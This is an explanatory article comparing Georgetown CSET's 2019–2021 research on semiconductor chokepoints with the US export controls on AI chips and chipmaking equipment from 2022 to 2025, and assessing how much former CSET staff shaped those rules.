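# CSET alumni and the US AI chip export controls of October 2022 to January 2025

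## CSET's research on chip chokepoints, 2019 to 2021

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C., studies how new technologies, especially artificial intelligence, affect national and international security. From 2019 its researchers argued that the United States and a few allies could limit China's access to advanced computer chips, because firms in those countries make nearly all the machines used to produce such chips. Several researchers later joined the White House staff under President Joe Biden. His administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China in October 2022, tightened the restrictions in October 2023 and December 2024, and in January 2025 proposed a licensing system for AI chip exports to most of the world.

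These restrictions are export controls, which require a company to get a government licence before it ships certain goods abroad. Officials can refuse the licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Any judgement of how much CSET influenced them has to start with what its researchers proposed and what they advised against.

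### Founding and funding

CSET began in January 2019 with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving. Georgetown University titled its announcement *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*. The founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. His first team included Helen Toner, who had worked for Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing, and Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown scholar of cybersecurity.

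Open Philanthropy explained its reasons for the grant, and its doubts, on the web page *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It expected governments to face growing demands for action on AI and wanted officials to have good advice when that happened. It also thought that security officials too often confused technological superiority with safety, when a race for superiority could itself cause accidents or set off an arms race. The risks it listed included premature regulation of AI and the centre's heavy dependence on Matheny. Two more grants in 2021 added about $47 million, bringing CSET's funding for 2019 to 2025 above $100 million by its own count.

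In their papers, CSET's chip researchers wanted to hold back China's chip industry, which is in some tension with the worry about arms races. The main reason they gave, though, was that if China had its own supply of advanced chips, it could put them to dangerous uses and nobody would have the leverage to object.

### How a chip is made, and who makes the machines

In August 2020 Buchanan wrote CSET's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, an introduction for policymakers that described modern AI as the product of data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. His example was GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI built from about 540 gigabytes of writing, an algorithm with 175 billion learned parameters, and days of work on high-performance computers. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but compute requires hardware. CSET's April 2020 primer *AI Chips*, by Saif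 Khan and Alexander Mann, argued that policy attention therefore falls on chips, because controls on general AI software and data would not work.

An AI chip is a processor that performs many similar calculations in parallel. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Khan and Mann estimate that AI chips are tens to thousands of times as efficient as ordinary processors for this work. A thousandfold gain equals 26 years of historical progress in ordinary processors. Old AI chips are a poor substitute for new ones because they use so much more power that the same job costs at least ten times as much.

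*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) describes chip production as a process of more than 1,000 steps in many countries. Engineers first lay out the circuit with electronic design automation (EDA) software, often adding ready-made design blocks licensed from other firms. Companies such as Nvidia design chips but hire a factory, or "fab", to make them. In the fab, a lithography machine projects the pattern of a photomask, a kind of stencil, onto a silicon wafer coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. Other machines deposit thin layers of material, etch parts of them away and inspect the result. The cycle repeats layer by layer, and then another plant tests and packages the chips.

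Each generation of this process is called a node and is named in nanometres (nm). Smaller numbers mean newer nodes, and each new node fits about twice as many transistors (the switches that do the calculating) in the same space as the one before. The leading node at the time was 5 nm, which only TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea had reached. SMIC, China's top chipmaker, was producing small volumes at 14 nm, about three generations behind. AI chips generally need a node of 16 nm or smaller.

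The most advanced node a fab can reach depends heavily on its lithography machines. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and cost more than $100 million each. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes them. The previous generation, immersion lithography machines, are used for nodes from about 45 to 7 nm. ASML dominates that market, and Nikon of Japan is the only other supplier. American and Japanese firms lead in machines for deposition, etching and inspection.

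CSET's researchers called an input a chokepoint if advanced chipmaking required it and only the United States and its allies supplied it. According to Khan, the strongest chokepoints are physical objects that are hard to copy, are expensive, depend on unwritten know-how, and come from very few suppliers. Lithography machines meet all these criteria. EDA software is a weaker chokepoint because it is easy to pirate, even though American firms held 96 per cent of the market.

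### Machines first, chips later

The argument first appeared in a short brief of December 2019, *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan 2019), which proposed that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan together deny China both EUV and immersion machines. Khan thought China lacked the experience that engineers acquire only by doing the work, rather than money or blueprints. He acknowledged that equipment firms would lose sales at least for a while (Applied Materials, the largest, earned 30 per cent of its revenue in China), that some might move operations to countries without controls, and that Beijing might retaliate. He also called his view of China's prospects preliminary.

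In July 2019 Buchanan (2019) testified to the Senate Banking Committee about which technology to control, saying that export controls are a legal tool and that both the tool and the technology have to be suitable. In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Flynn (2020) argued that controls on general AI software would fail, because most of it is free on the internet, and would drive talent out of the United States. Existing rules already covered software and data for specific military uses. Flynn considered chipmaking equipment the promising candidate because the machines are large, few in number, easy to define and hard to steal.

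Flynn wrote that AI chips themselves were "not yet a promising target". If Washington cut off chips while China could still buy chipmaking equipment, he argued, China would use the equipment to make its own chips. His evidence was the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. After US controls stopped Intel from supplying its Xeon processors, the builders turned to a Chinese design, and the machine ranked as the world's fastest for two years. Chinese chip designers gained experience and hundreds of millions of dollars that Intel would otherwise have earned. This is only one case, and a state supercomputer doesn't have to compete on price as a commercial product does. Flynn's argument also depends heavily on the Chinese processors having been made with imported equipment, and he could say only that they may have been. He did accept carefully targeted end-use and end-user controls on chips, which depend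 on what a product is for or who buys it.

*Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020), also published in February 2020, discusses the partners the policy would need. Tarun Chhabra, later a White House official, was one of its five authors. Most of its ten initiatives concern cooperation on matters such as data, privacy and technical standards, but the third is titled "Exploit hardware chokepoints". It calls for the United States to work with the Netherlands and Japan on controls for lithography equipment, and with Japan on controls for deposition, etching and inspection equipment. Here too, chips would be addressed after equipment. If the equipment controls went ahead, Washington would then agree with Taiwan and South Korea on the terms for selling China leading-edge AI chips.

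In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, published in April, Khan and Flynn (2020) argued that equipment firms would lose little in the long run if China could not build leading chip factories. They reasoned that the industry has room for very few such factories, counting 94 companies able to make chips at 180 nm or below, 26 at 45 nm or below and three at 5 nm. World demand for chips does not depend on where they are made, so if China could not build a factory, a company in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States would build one and buy much the same machines. ASML's chief executive had said something similar about the Dutch government's recent decision not to renew a licence for EUV sales to China.

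The two authors wanted governments to refuse licences for lithography machines able to make chips at 45 nm or below. They wanted sales to China of chips for peaceful commercial use to continue, so that Chinese factories would not gain captive customers. They calculated that China's share of world chip capacity could fall from 15.2 to 10.6 per cent, or from 3 to 0.2 per cent when adjusted for quality. These figures assume that China loses all its capacity at 45 nm and below, and do not measure how likely that loss was.

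### The controls already in force

*U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan, October 2020) surveyed the existing export rules and found them broad in places but lenient. BIS required a licence to export listed technologies to any buyer in China, but its officers decided applications case by case and approved most of them. The list did not include GPUs, and the only lithography scanners on it were EUV machines, although the earlier papers had described immersion machines as controlled too. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China more than doubled between 2014 and 2019.

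BIS applied stricter controls to buyers on its Entity List, and these provided the best evidence that equipment controls could work. In 2018 BIS listed Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese maker of memory chips that had just built a $6 billion plant, over alleged theft of trade secrets. Engineers from the American equipment firms left, ASML's followed, and the company halted operations in 2019. But Jinhua was a newcomer still installing its machines, and an established chipmaker with working production lines could keep operating longer.

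BIS used the foreign direct product rule against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The rule extends US controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology or equipment. In 2020, BIS expanded it to require any fab in the world that used American machines to get a licence to make chips for Huawei, and TSMC complied.

### The January 2021 plan

Khan's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* combined these lines of research into one plan, with a decision tree for officials to follow. The plan recommended three goals in a specific order.

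| Goal | Options |
|---|---|
| 1. Slow the building of Chinese chip factories | 1A: lithography machines only. 1B: other chipmaking machines only. 1C: both. 2: photomasks, photoresists and mask-making machines. 3: EDA software that supports Chinese factories |
| 2. Slow the improvement of Chinese chip design | 4A: EDA software for Chinese designers. 4B: licences to chip designs. 5: the technical files that let EDA firms support an advanced factory's process |
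| 3. Control China's access to chips | 6A: direct exports of chips. 6B: chips from abroad whose makers use American or allied equipment or software. 6C: chips from abroad that contain American or allied designs. 7: designs for manufacture in China. 8: large purchases of cloud computing |

Khan preferred controls on chip factories. He saw controls on chip design as a fallback if factory controls failed or proved politically impossible, because design controls would reduce American software firms' sales and piracy would make the controls less effective. He ranked controls on chips themselves last, and thought they made sense only if China still had to import chips.

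He weighed three packages of export controls on chipmaking equipment. Controlling only lithography would be simple and precise, since a fab can't use the rest of its line without the right lithography machine, but the Dutch might refuse and China could put all its subsidies into one technology. If the Dutch refused, the United States and Japan could control other machines, such as advanced etching and inspection tools, but the rules would be more complicated and would probably work for a shorter time. The third option was to control all the equipment as insurance. China would then have to replace every kind of machine at once, and the United States would have a better case to put to the Dutch and Japanese governments because it would be giving up sales of its own.

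The plan also needed a cut-off node. Khan compared four options and estimated how much gross margin (revenue minus the cost of goods sold) equipment firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands would lose from two years of lower sales.

| Controls cover equipment for | Cost of chips outside the limit, against 5 nm chips | Lost gross margin over two years | Khan's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
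| 45 nm and below | 25 times | $8.2 billion | Moderately effective in the near term; China already has much capacity here |
| 28 nm and below | 13 times | $6.3 billion | Highly effective in at least the near term; China is trying to build its own tools |
| 16 nm and below | 5 times | $920 million | Highly effective in the medium or long term |
| 5 nm and below | Less than 2 times | Minimal | Lasting, but perhaps too limited to matter |

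A limit at 16 nm would leave China with chips that cost five times as much for the same work. A limit at 28 nm would raise that to 13 times, but the equipment firms would lose nearly seven times as much, and Chinese industry was already working on replacements. Khan thought either limit would last longer than the stricter one at 45 nm, which he and Flynn had favoured nine months earlier. He suggested that governments cover the firms' losses with research funding.

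He added that licensing officers should apply a presumption of denial to Chinese factories, refusing applications unless there was a strong reason to approve them. Under case-by-case review, he argued, officers would go on approving most applications and the controls would have little effect. He said factories in China that belonged to American or allied companies could keep their supplies if they obeyed the rules on chips, but governments should restrict new factories of this kind.

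Khan recommended that every country making a controlled item join the controls, and that no country control items China can already make. The existing export control forum, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members including Russia, so he wanted a smaller body of chip-producing democracies. A later CSET brief, *Preserving the Chokepoints* (2022), supports the concern about acting alone. Applied Materials did half its manufacturing in Singapore, and ordinary unilateral US controls would typically not stop shipments from there to China.

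### Why not simply stop selling chips?

Khan insisted that chip exports should stay "broadly permitted for peaceful, commercial uses". He argued that ordinary companies should be able to buy chips, but that the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human-rights violators and the military's partners should get none.

Khan argued against broad chip controls mainly because he expected them to do severe and irreparable harm to the American industry. Equipment firms that lose a factory customer in Shanghai can sell to a new factory in Arizona, but chip designers that lose their Chinese customers have no comparable market to turn to. Chinese private buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while Chinese state subsidies to chipmaking were about $15 billion a year. Khan also wanted to spare China's wider economy and lower the risk of retaliation. He expected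 that refusing sales to China's military would cost sellers little, because the US Defense Department uses less than 1 per cent of the world's chips and he doubted that China's military used much more.

The weak point is that buyers are hard to tell apart. In his discussion of cloud computing, Khan noted that a Chinese organisation could set up a shell company in the United States and rent the chips anonymously, without any export taking place. He proposed that cloud providers check the identity and purpose of customers whose purchases exceeded a large threshold, and that these customers need a licence wherever exporting the same chips would require one. He left the question of which law could support this to further research.

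He suggested monitoring AI chip sales before restricting them. Sellers would report, perhaps every quarter, who in "countries of concern" bought powerful AI chips for data centres, which types and how many. A performance threshold could separate these chips from the ones in phones. Governments could then block sales to particular buyers who developed AI for military purposes, or unsafely or unethically in ways that might push others to take less care over safety. He considered the foreign direct product rule the simplest and most powerful way to enforce this, though for chip controls in general he preferred agreement with the countries that had the chip factories.

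### Forecasts

The authors committed themselves to a good many predictions that later events could test. Some were conditional on controls that did not yet exist.

- China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade (Khan, December 2019). Without foreign lithography, deposition, etching and inspection machines, its factories would eventually fall back to 90 nm at best.
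- Broader controls on AI chips, without stricter ones on equipment first, would lead China to replace imports with its own chips (Flynn, February 2020).
- The Dutch ban on EUV sales would keep Chinese factories from getting past 7 nm for the foreseeable future (Khan and Flynn, April 2020).
- China would have no commercial EUV machine for at least a decade, and perhaps never (Khan, January 2021). ASML itself had needed ten years to get from its first sale of an EUV machine to mass production.
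- With controls on equipment and on the technical data for repairs, China might fail to maintain even its existing 14 nm and 28 nm lines. Khan marked this one as more speculative.
- Equipment makers would lose revenue in the near term and very little in the long term.
- China might restrict exports of rare earths or gallium, a metal that some specialised chips require, and might penalise foreign companies. Khan rated the gallium risk as moderate and thought drastic action against foreign companies unlikely, because it would drive supply chains out of China.

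## The rules of 2022 to 2025 compared with the CSET proposals

Between October 2022 and January 2025, BIS issued four main sets of rules on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. It published them in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of regulations, with long explanations of its reasons. Comparing these texts with the CSET papers can show which ideas they share, but not who got an idea from whom. BIS also had some precedents of its own. It had used the foreign direct product rule against Huawei in 2020. In December 2020, a month before Khan published his plan, it put SMIC on the Entity List with a presumption of denial for items needed only to make chips at 10 nm and below.

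### October 2022: chips, supercomputers and factories

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) took effect in stages between 7 and 21 October. BIS justified the rule by citing China's use of advanced computing to design weapons, including nuclear weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens.

Companies now needed a licence to sell certain AI chips to anyone in China, and BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. The requirement covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions, and whose speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was at least 4,800. BIS gave the example of 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Both properties matter for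 large AI models because training is spread over many chips that constantly exchange results. A new foreign direct product rule extended the requirement to chips made abroad, such as those that TSMC makes for Nvidia.

Weaker chips also needed a licence if the seller knew they were going into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 million billion calculations per second at 64-bit precision within 41,600 cubic feet. It also tightened the rules on foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. These included the facial-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii, and the supercomputing centre in Wuxi that houses the Sunway TaihuLight. Flynn used the TaihuLight as an example of a chip ban that backfired.

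For chipmaking, BIS looked mainly at what a Chinese factory produced. Sellers needed a licence to supply any item under US export jurisdiction, however ordinary, to a factory in China that made one of these products:

- logic chips at 16 or 14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that most chipmakers use at those nodes
- NAND memory, used for storage, with 128 or more layers
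- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at a half-pitch of 18 nm or less

Exporters also needed a licence to send parts to Chinese companies that were building their own chipmaking machines, and to send eleven types of deposition equipment to any Chinese factory. Finally, BIS restricted "U.S. persons", a legal term that includes American citizens, permanent residents and companies. They needed a licence to ship or service equipment for an advanced Chinese factory, even if the equipment was wholly foreign, or to help others do so.

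The chipmaking half of the rule is close to Khan's plan of January 2021. Its limit for logic chips is the 16 nm option in his table. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also adopted the presumption of denial he had asked for, except for factories in China whose owners are headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries. It reviewed those applications case by case. Khan had also wanted to keep such factories supplied. He had recommended that no country control items China can already make, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) later described the agency's targets as "key gateway items" that Chinese companies needed and China did not produce.

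The 16 nm limit is weaker evidence of a link than it looks, because the industry's change to non-planar transistors makes it a natural place to draw a line. Khan favored controls on lithography, which he thought the most precise target, but the new entries on the list of machines covered only deposition, a field in which American firms are strong. That resembles his fallback plan if the Dutch refused to cooperate. Even then he had expected Japan to act alongside the United States, whereas BIS called the new controls "unilateral". The limits on U.S. persons do not match any option in his decision tree, although the Fujian Jinhua case had shown how much a factory depends on visiting engineers.

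The chip half of the rule departs much further from the papers. Khan wanted ordinary Chinese companies to be able to keep buying chips, but BIS refused civilian buyers as well as the state and the military. BIS argued that exporters could no longer tell which sales were purely civilian, because China's policy of military-civil fusion has civilian companies share technology with the armed forces. That difficulty is the weak point in Khan's proposal. BIS expected the whole rule to produce about 1,700 extra licence applications a year, 1,600 of them for advanced chips and the computers that contain them.

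Flynn had warned that a chip ban would backfire if China could still buy chipmaking equipment. BIS restricted both at once, so his objection does not apply to the American rule by itself. But Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell that equipment to China.

### The Netherlands and Japan

American officials had sought Dutch and Japanese cooperation before October 2022 but had not got a commitment. Talks continued through the autumn, and President Biden hosted the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, on 13 January 2023 and the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, on 17 January. On 27 January officials from the three countries reached an agreement in Washington. The governments did not publish it, so its terms became known only as the two allies wrote their own rules.

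Japan began controlling exports of 23 more types of chipmaking equipment on 23 July 2023, including machines for lithography, deposition, etching and cleaning. From 1 September, the Netherlands required export licences for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, starting with the NXT:2000i, and for some deposition equipment. It already controlled EUV machines. Neither country named China in its rules.

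The terms are secret, so any account of why the allies agreed is partly inference. The United States had already given up some of its own sales, which Khan had expected to strengthen its case. It could also have tried to control Dutch and Japanese machines through the foreign direct product rule, and both governments knew how the rule had worked against Huawei.

The rules involved the countries and machines that CSET had named since 2019, but CSET's researchers wanted the allies to act together, and the United States acted first. The Dutch rule came almost eleven months after the American one, and Chinese factories could use that time to buy machines. In its replies to public comments, BIS argued that even a six-month delay to its own rule would have let Chinese buyers acquire key machines and stockpile parts. A long negotiation with the allies before the rule would have given them the same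 opportunity.

The agreement didn't settle every difference. In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over some older ASML immersion machines that the Dutch rule had left out, if they contained any American parts and were going to advanced factories in China.

### October 2023: new thresholds and more countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the controls a year later. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) dealt with equipment and recorded that the controls had also applied to Macau since January 2023. The chip rule made larger changes. BIS had learned that some chips below its limits were nearly as good for training AI models as those above. It also cited reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China.

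The new limits used two measures. Total processing performance is essentially the old product of speed and bit length, calculated by a clearer method. Performance density is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS added density because a buyer could otherwise get round a limit on single chips by combining many small ones.

| Type of data-centre chip | Limits | Sale to China |
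|---|---|---|
| Most powerful | Performance of 4,800 or more; or 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Less powerful | Performance from 2,400 to below 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which has 25 days to review the sale |

Chips that companies neither designed nor marketed for data centres were exempt below 4,800. Above that level, sellers had to notify BIS.

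In reply to a comment, BIS wrote that it was keeping the test for the speed of data exchange. But the new limits contain no such test, and National Law Review, a legal news site, lists the test's removal among the changes.

The licence requirement now also covered other countries that the United States considers national security or missile technology risks, or that are under a US arms embargo. BIS would normally approve licences for most of the countries outside the embargo group, unless the buyer or its parent company was headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Those buyers needed a licence for the most powerful chips wherever in the world they were located.

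### Three Nvidia chips under the two rules

The A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, shows how the first test worked. Nvidia lists its speed as 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but BIS did not count it.) The A100 exchanges data with other chips at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both thresholds.

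Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800. It had the A100's processor and the same score of 4,992, but Nvidia had reduced its data exchange rate to 400 gigabytes per second. The new chip control covered only chips that met both thresholds, so the A800 needed no licence under it. A large cluster of A800s would lose some time exchanging data between chips, but each chip could calculate as fast as an A100.

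In October 2023 BIS dropped the communication test. A score of 4,800 was now enough, and the A800 needed a licence.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had much less processing power. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 2,368. That is 1.3 per cent below 2,400, where the first limit for less powerful chips starts. The other limit starts at 1,600 but applies only to chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has a density of about 2.9 (2,368 divided by 814), because it has the same 814-square-millimetre processor as Nvidia's H100 with much of its capacity disabled.

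| Chip | Data exchange (gigabytes per second) | Total processing performance | Performance density | Licence needed under October 2022 limits | Licence or notice needed under October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No | No |

The H20 exchanges data with other chips faster than the A100, and its memory is about twice as fast as that of the best A100. Memory speed matters a great deal when a trained model answers users, but neither rule set a limit on it. Both times, Nvidia reduced only the property that BIS had chosen to measure.

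The CSET papers barely discussed this kind of redesign, since they didn't propose a general ban that a seller would want to design around. Other parts of the 2023 rule do resemble their proposals. BIS's notice system for less powerful chips is similar to the sales reports Khan had suggested, except that the notice comes before the sale and officials can object.

The rules and the CSET proposals also overlap on cloud computing. A commenter pointed out that Chinese users could rent restricted computing power abroad. BIS replied that it shared the concern, and asked cloud companies for their views on rules requiring them to check their customers' identities. Khan had proposed such checks in 2021, but BIS did not impose them in this rule.

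### December 2024: memory and more machines

The next rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), took effect on 2 December, with compliance due by 31 December for most provisions, according to the government notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024). The law firm Morgan Lewis summarised it and a companion rule in *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). BIS added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software for developing or producing chips. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List and applied special restrictions on foreign-made items to sixteen new or existing entries.

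The main new measure was a control on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to AI chips. The law firm Thompson Hine notes that this memory is important for both training and running AI models at scale. Because the control applied to memory sold separately, it made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own AI chips but did not affect the H20, whose memory Nvidia sells in the same package as the processor. A licence exception allowed some sales to American and certain allied-owned companies in the restricted countries.

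High-bandwidth memory does not appear in Khan's 2021 decision tree, but it fits CSET's definition of a chokepoint. Advanced AI chips depend on it, and nearly all of it came from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron. The software controls have a counterpart in Khan's plan, which covered design software that supports Chinese factories.

The December rule also applied the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking machines. BIS could now require a licence for machines that Applied Materials made in Singapore, closing the gap that CSET had pointed out in 2022. The December rule exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and some other countries, so the January 2023 agreement still governed most of what Japanese and Dutch companies sold.

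### January 2025: a licence for the whole world

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to any country. Earlier controls had applied only to China and a limited number of other countries. The framework took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May.

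BIS divided the world into three groups, which the law firm Perkins Coie lists by name. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes how BIS treated each group.

| Group | Members | Treatment of chip licences |
|---|---|---|
| Close partners | 18 countries and territories besides the United States, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | Presumption of approval |
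| Middle group | All others, including India | Presumption of approval up to a national cap for 2025 to 2027, then presumption of denial |
| Embargoed countries | Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran | Presumption of denial |

The standard cap for each country, whatever its size, was 790 million units of total processing performance over the three years. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the cap equals roughly 50,000 H100s, a figure Perkins Coie also gives. Governments that gave the US government certain assurances could get a higher allocation, and data-centre operators that met security conditions could qualify for separate authorisations.

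BIS also controlled model weights for the first time. Weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone who has them can run the model without paying to train it. The control covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations whose developers had not published the weights.

BIS argued that every export of advanced AI, or of the chips to build it, creates some risk of theft or diversion to China. It also wanted the largest training clusters to be in low-risk countries. It said the dangers of advanced models included helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, and harm that could occur without malicious intent. The 2022 rule had focused on what the Chinese state might do. These two newer concerns are closer to the worries about accidents in Open Philanthropy's case for funding CSET.

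As a policy for selling chips, though, the framework is further from the CSET papers than any earlier rule. It required a licence even for sales to friendly democracies and capped sales to most of the world. The favoured group somewhat resembles the small body of chip-producing democracies that Khan had proposed, since it contains the main allied producers of chips and chipmaking machines. But Khan wanted those countries to decide on controls together, whereas the US government wrote this rule and chose the group's members itself.

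BIS exempted published models from its control on model weights, so Flynn's objection to controlling freely available software has less force here. Weights are still files, however, and much easier to copy than lithography machines, which CSET had recommended controlling because they are hard to copy.

The framework was never used in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced the framework's withdrawal in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) release *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The release said the requirements were burdensome, would have stifled American innovation, and reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status". BIS told its enforcement officers not to enforce the rule, and promised a formal repeal and a replacement. The repeal did not follow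 at once. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), a copy of the regulations checked on 28 July, still listed the close partners, and its space for countries that had earned a higher cap was empty.

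## Which CSET alumni shaped the rules, and how much

The rules share several ideas with CSET's papers, but the White House papers that could show whether CSET alumni put them there are mostly still closed. The fullest accounts therefore come from interviews conducted after President Biden left office. Noah Berman and Eliot Chen of The Wire China, a news magazine, spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, many of them anonymously, for *Walling Off China* (2025). Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia interviewed 33 former Biden officials for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and they admit that some interviewees may have exaggerated their own importance.

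The two accounts are not independent. The Carnegie study cites the magazine article repeatedly, and its acknowledgements list several people whose role in the controls is in question. Where the accounts agree, it may be because the same few people were sources for both. Interviews like these are good evidence of who took part and of disputes that officials on both sides describe, but much weaker evidence of whose argument persuaded the president.

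### The four alumni

Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had the broadest post. As deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, he worked for both the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates security policy across departments, and the White House science office. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he served from March 2021 to June 2022, so he left four months before the first rule came out. The accounts describe him recruiting and overseeing people, but don't attribute any particular provision to him.

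Tarun Chhabra was the NSC's senior director for technology and national security from the start of the administration. He later rose to deputy assistant to the president, and seems to have stayed until the end. Indiaspora's *Tarun Chhabra*, a short profile, lists earlier work on the NSC staff and as a Pentagon speechwriter. Several former officials told The Wire China that he was a key architect of the controls because he got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to work together. One of the people who praised his sense of purpose had worked at Commerce, which often wanted looser rules than the NSC did, so the praise is more convincing than a friend's would be.

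Saif Khan, who wrote CSET's January 2021 plan, became an NSC director for technology and national security. ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, lists him as a visiting professor during the same period. According to his biography at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, he later advised the House committee on China, served as counselor to the Secretary of Commerce and coordinated AI policy at the Commerce Department. The biography gives no dates, so it is unclear whether he worked for the committee or Commerce first, but the House created the committee only in January 2023. The Wire China says Khan helped design the Biden controls but doesn't specify which ones.

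Ben Buchanan, on loan from Georgetown, was first NSC director for technology and national security, then special adviser on AI in the office of the White House chief of staff, according to *International AI Policy* (2024), a transcript from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In a late 2025 ChinaTalk podcast interview, *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he named the small group that pressed for the controls from 2021 as Chhabra, Khan, Chris McGuire, Teddy Collins and himself. At least three of the five had worked at CSET.

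### Officials from elsewhere

McGuire was not a CSET alumnus, although The Wire China lists him with "other CSET alumni". He was a State Department official who had directed research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created. The most technical part of the job was identifying chokepoints and the legal means to control them. According to the Carnegie Endowment study, McGuire, Chhabra and the NSC's international economics staff led this work.

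Other specialists worked on export controls as their regular job. Thomas Krueger coordinated the departments' positions on export controls at the NSC from 2020 to 2022, according to Just Security's *Thomas Krueger*, so he started under President Trump. Kate Koren had a central role in designing and carrying out the policy at BIS after twenty years in naval intelligence, according to CSIS's *Kate Koren*. Neither biography mentions CSET.

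The officials with the most authority had not come from CSET either. Jake Sullivan was national security adviser, Gina Raimondo was Secretary of Commerce, and Alan Estevez ran BIS under her after 36 years at the Defense Department. Estevez now sits on CSET's advisory board, which he joined after leaving government. Kevin Wolf, a lawyer and former Commerce official, was a CSET fellow but had no post in the Biden administration.

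### From the transition to October 2022

The Wire China reports that before Biden took office, the future staff had instructions to start on export controls for chipmaking equipment. The incoming leadership therefore either already wanted such controls or had chosen these people partly for what they had written. Controls on AI chips were added to the plan as an extension, and CSET's papers follow the same order.

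Sullivan gave the group an institution to work from, the NSC's technology directorate. He said in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan* that he had created it "from whole cloth" and considered it his own responsibility to stay on top of its issues, including chip controls. By the summer of 2021, the directorate had set out its approach in an internal strategy paper, and the Principals Committee, the NSC's cabinet-level body, had approved it. A first plan for the controls was ready by late 2021.

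The Carnegie Endowment study takes both dates from one interview with an unnamed former senior White House official. The second date has some other support. Two people told The Wire China that Sullivan asked at a Christmas party in 2021 why the United States shouldn't use the foreign direct product rule against Russia too, if it was planning to use it against China.

Publication took about ten more months. Officials agreed that some controls were necessary but disagreed on how far to go. The Carnegie Endowment study puts the NSC and the Defense, State and Energy departments on one side, and the Treasury, Commerce and the US Trade Representative on the other. It also attributes the delay to industry lobbying. That is hard to reconcile with The Wire China's report that the October rule surprised Nvidia, and with the fact that officials prepared it in secret. Nvidia's lobbying probably mattered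 more for the later rules.

Biden had signed off on the controls by early 2022, according to The Wire China. Former officials recall that he wanted them to be "surgical", although he told his team to "go for the jugular" in technological competition with China in general. Talks with the Netherlands and Japan were moving slowly, but Nvidia was about to begin full production of its H100 chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it.

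Then, in August, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China responded with large military exercises around the island. One official told the Carnegie Endowment researchers that this "enabled us to pull the trigger". Another told The Wire China that the steps were already well under way and that the controls were not a direct response. Both can be true if the exercises affected the timing of the controls but not their content. On 26 August the government privately told Nvidia that it needed licences to sell the A100 and H100 to China and Russia, and the full rule followed on 7 October.

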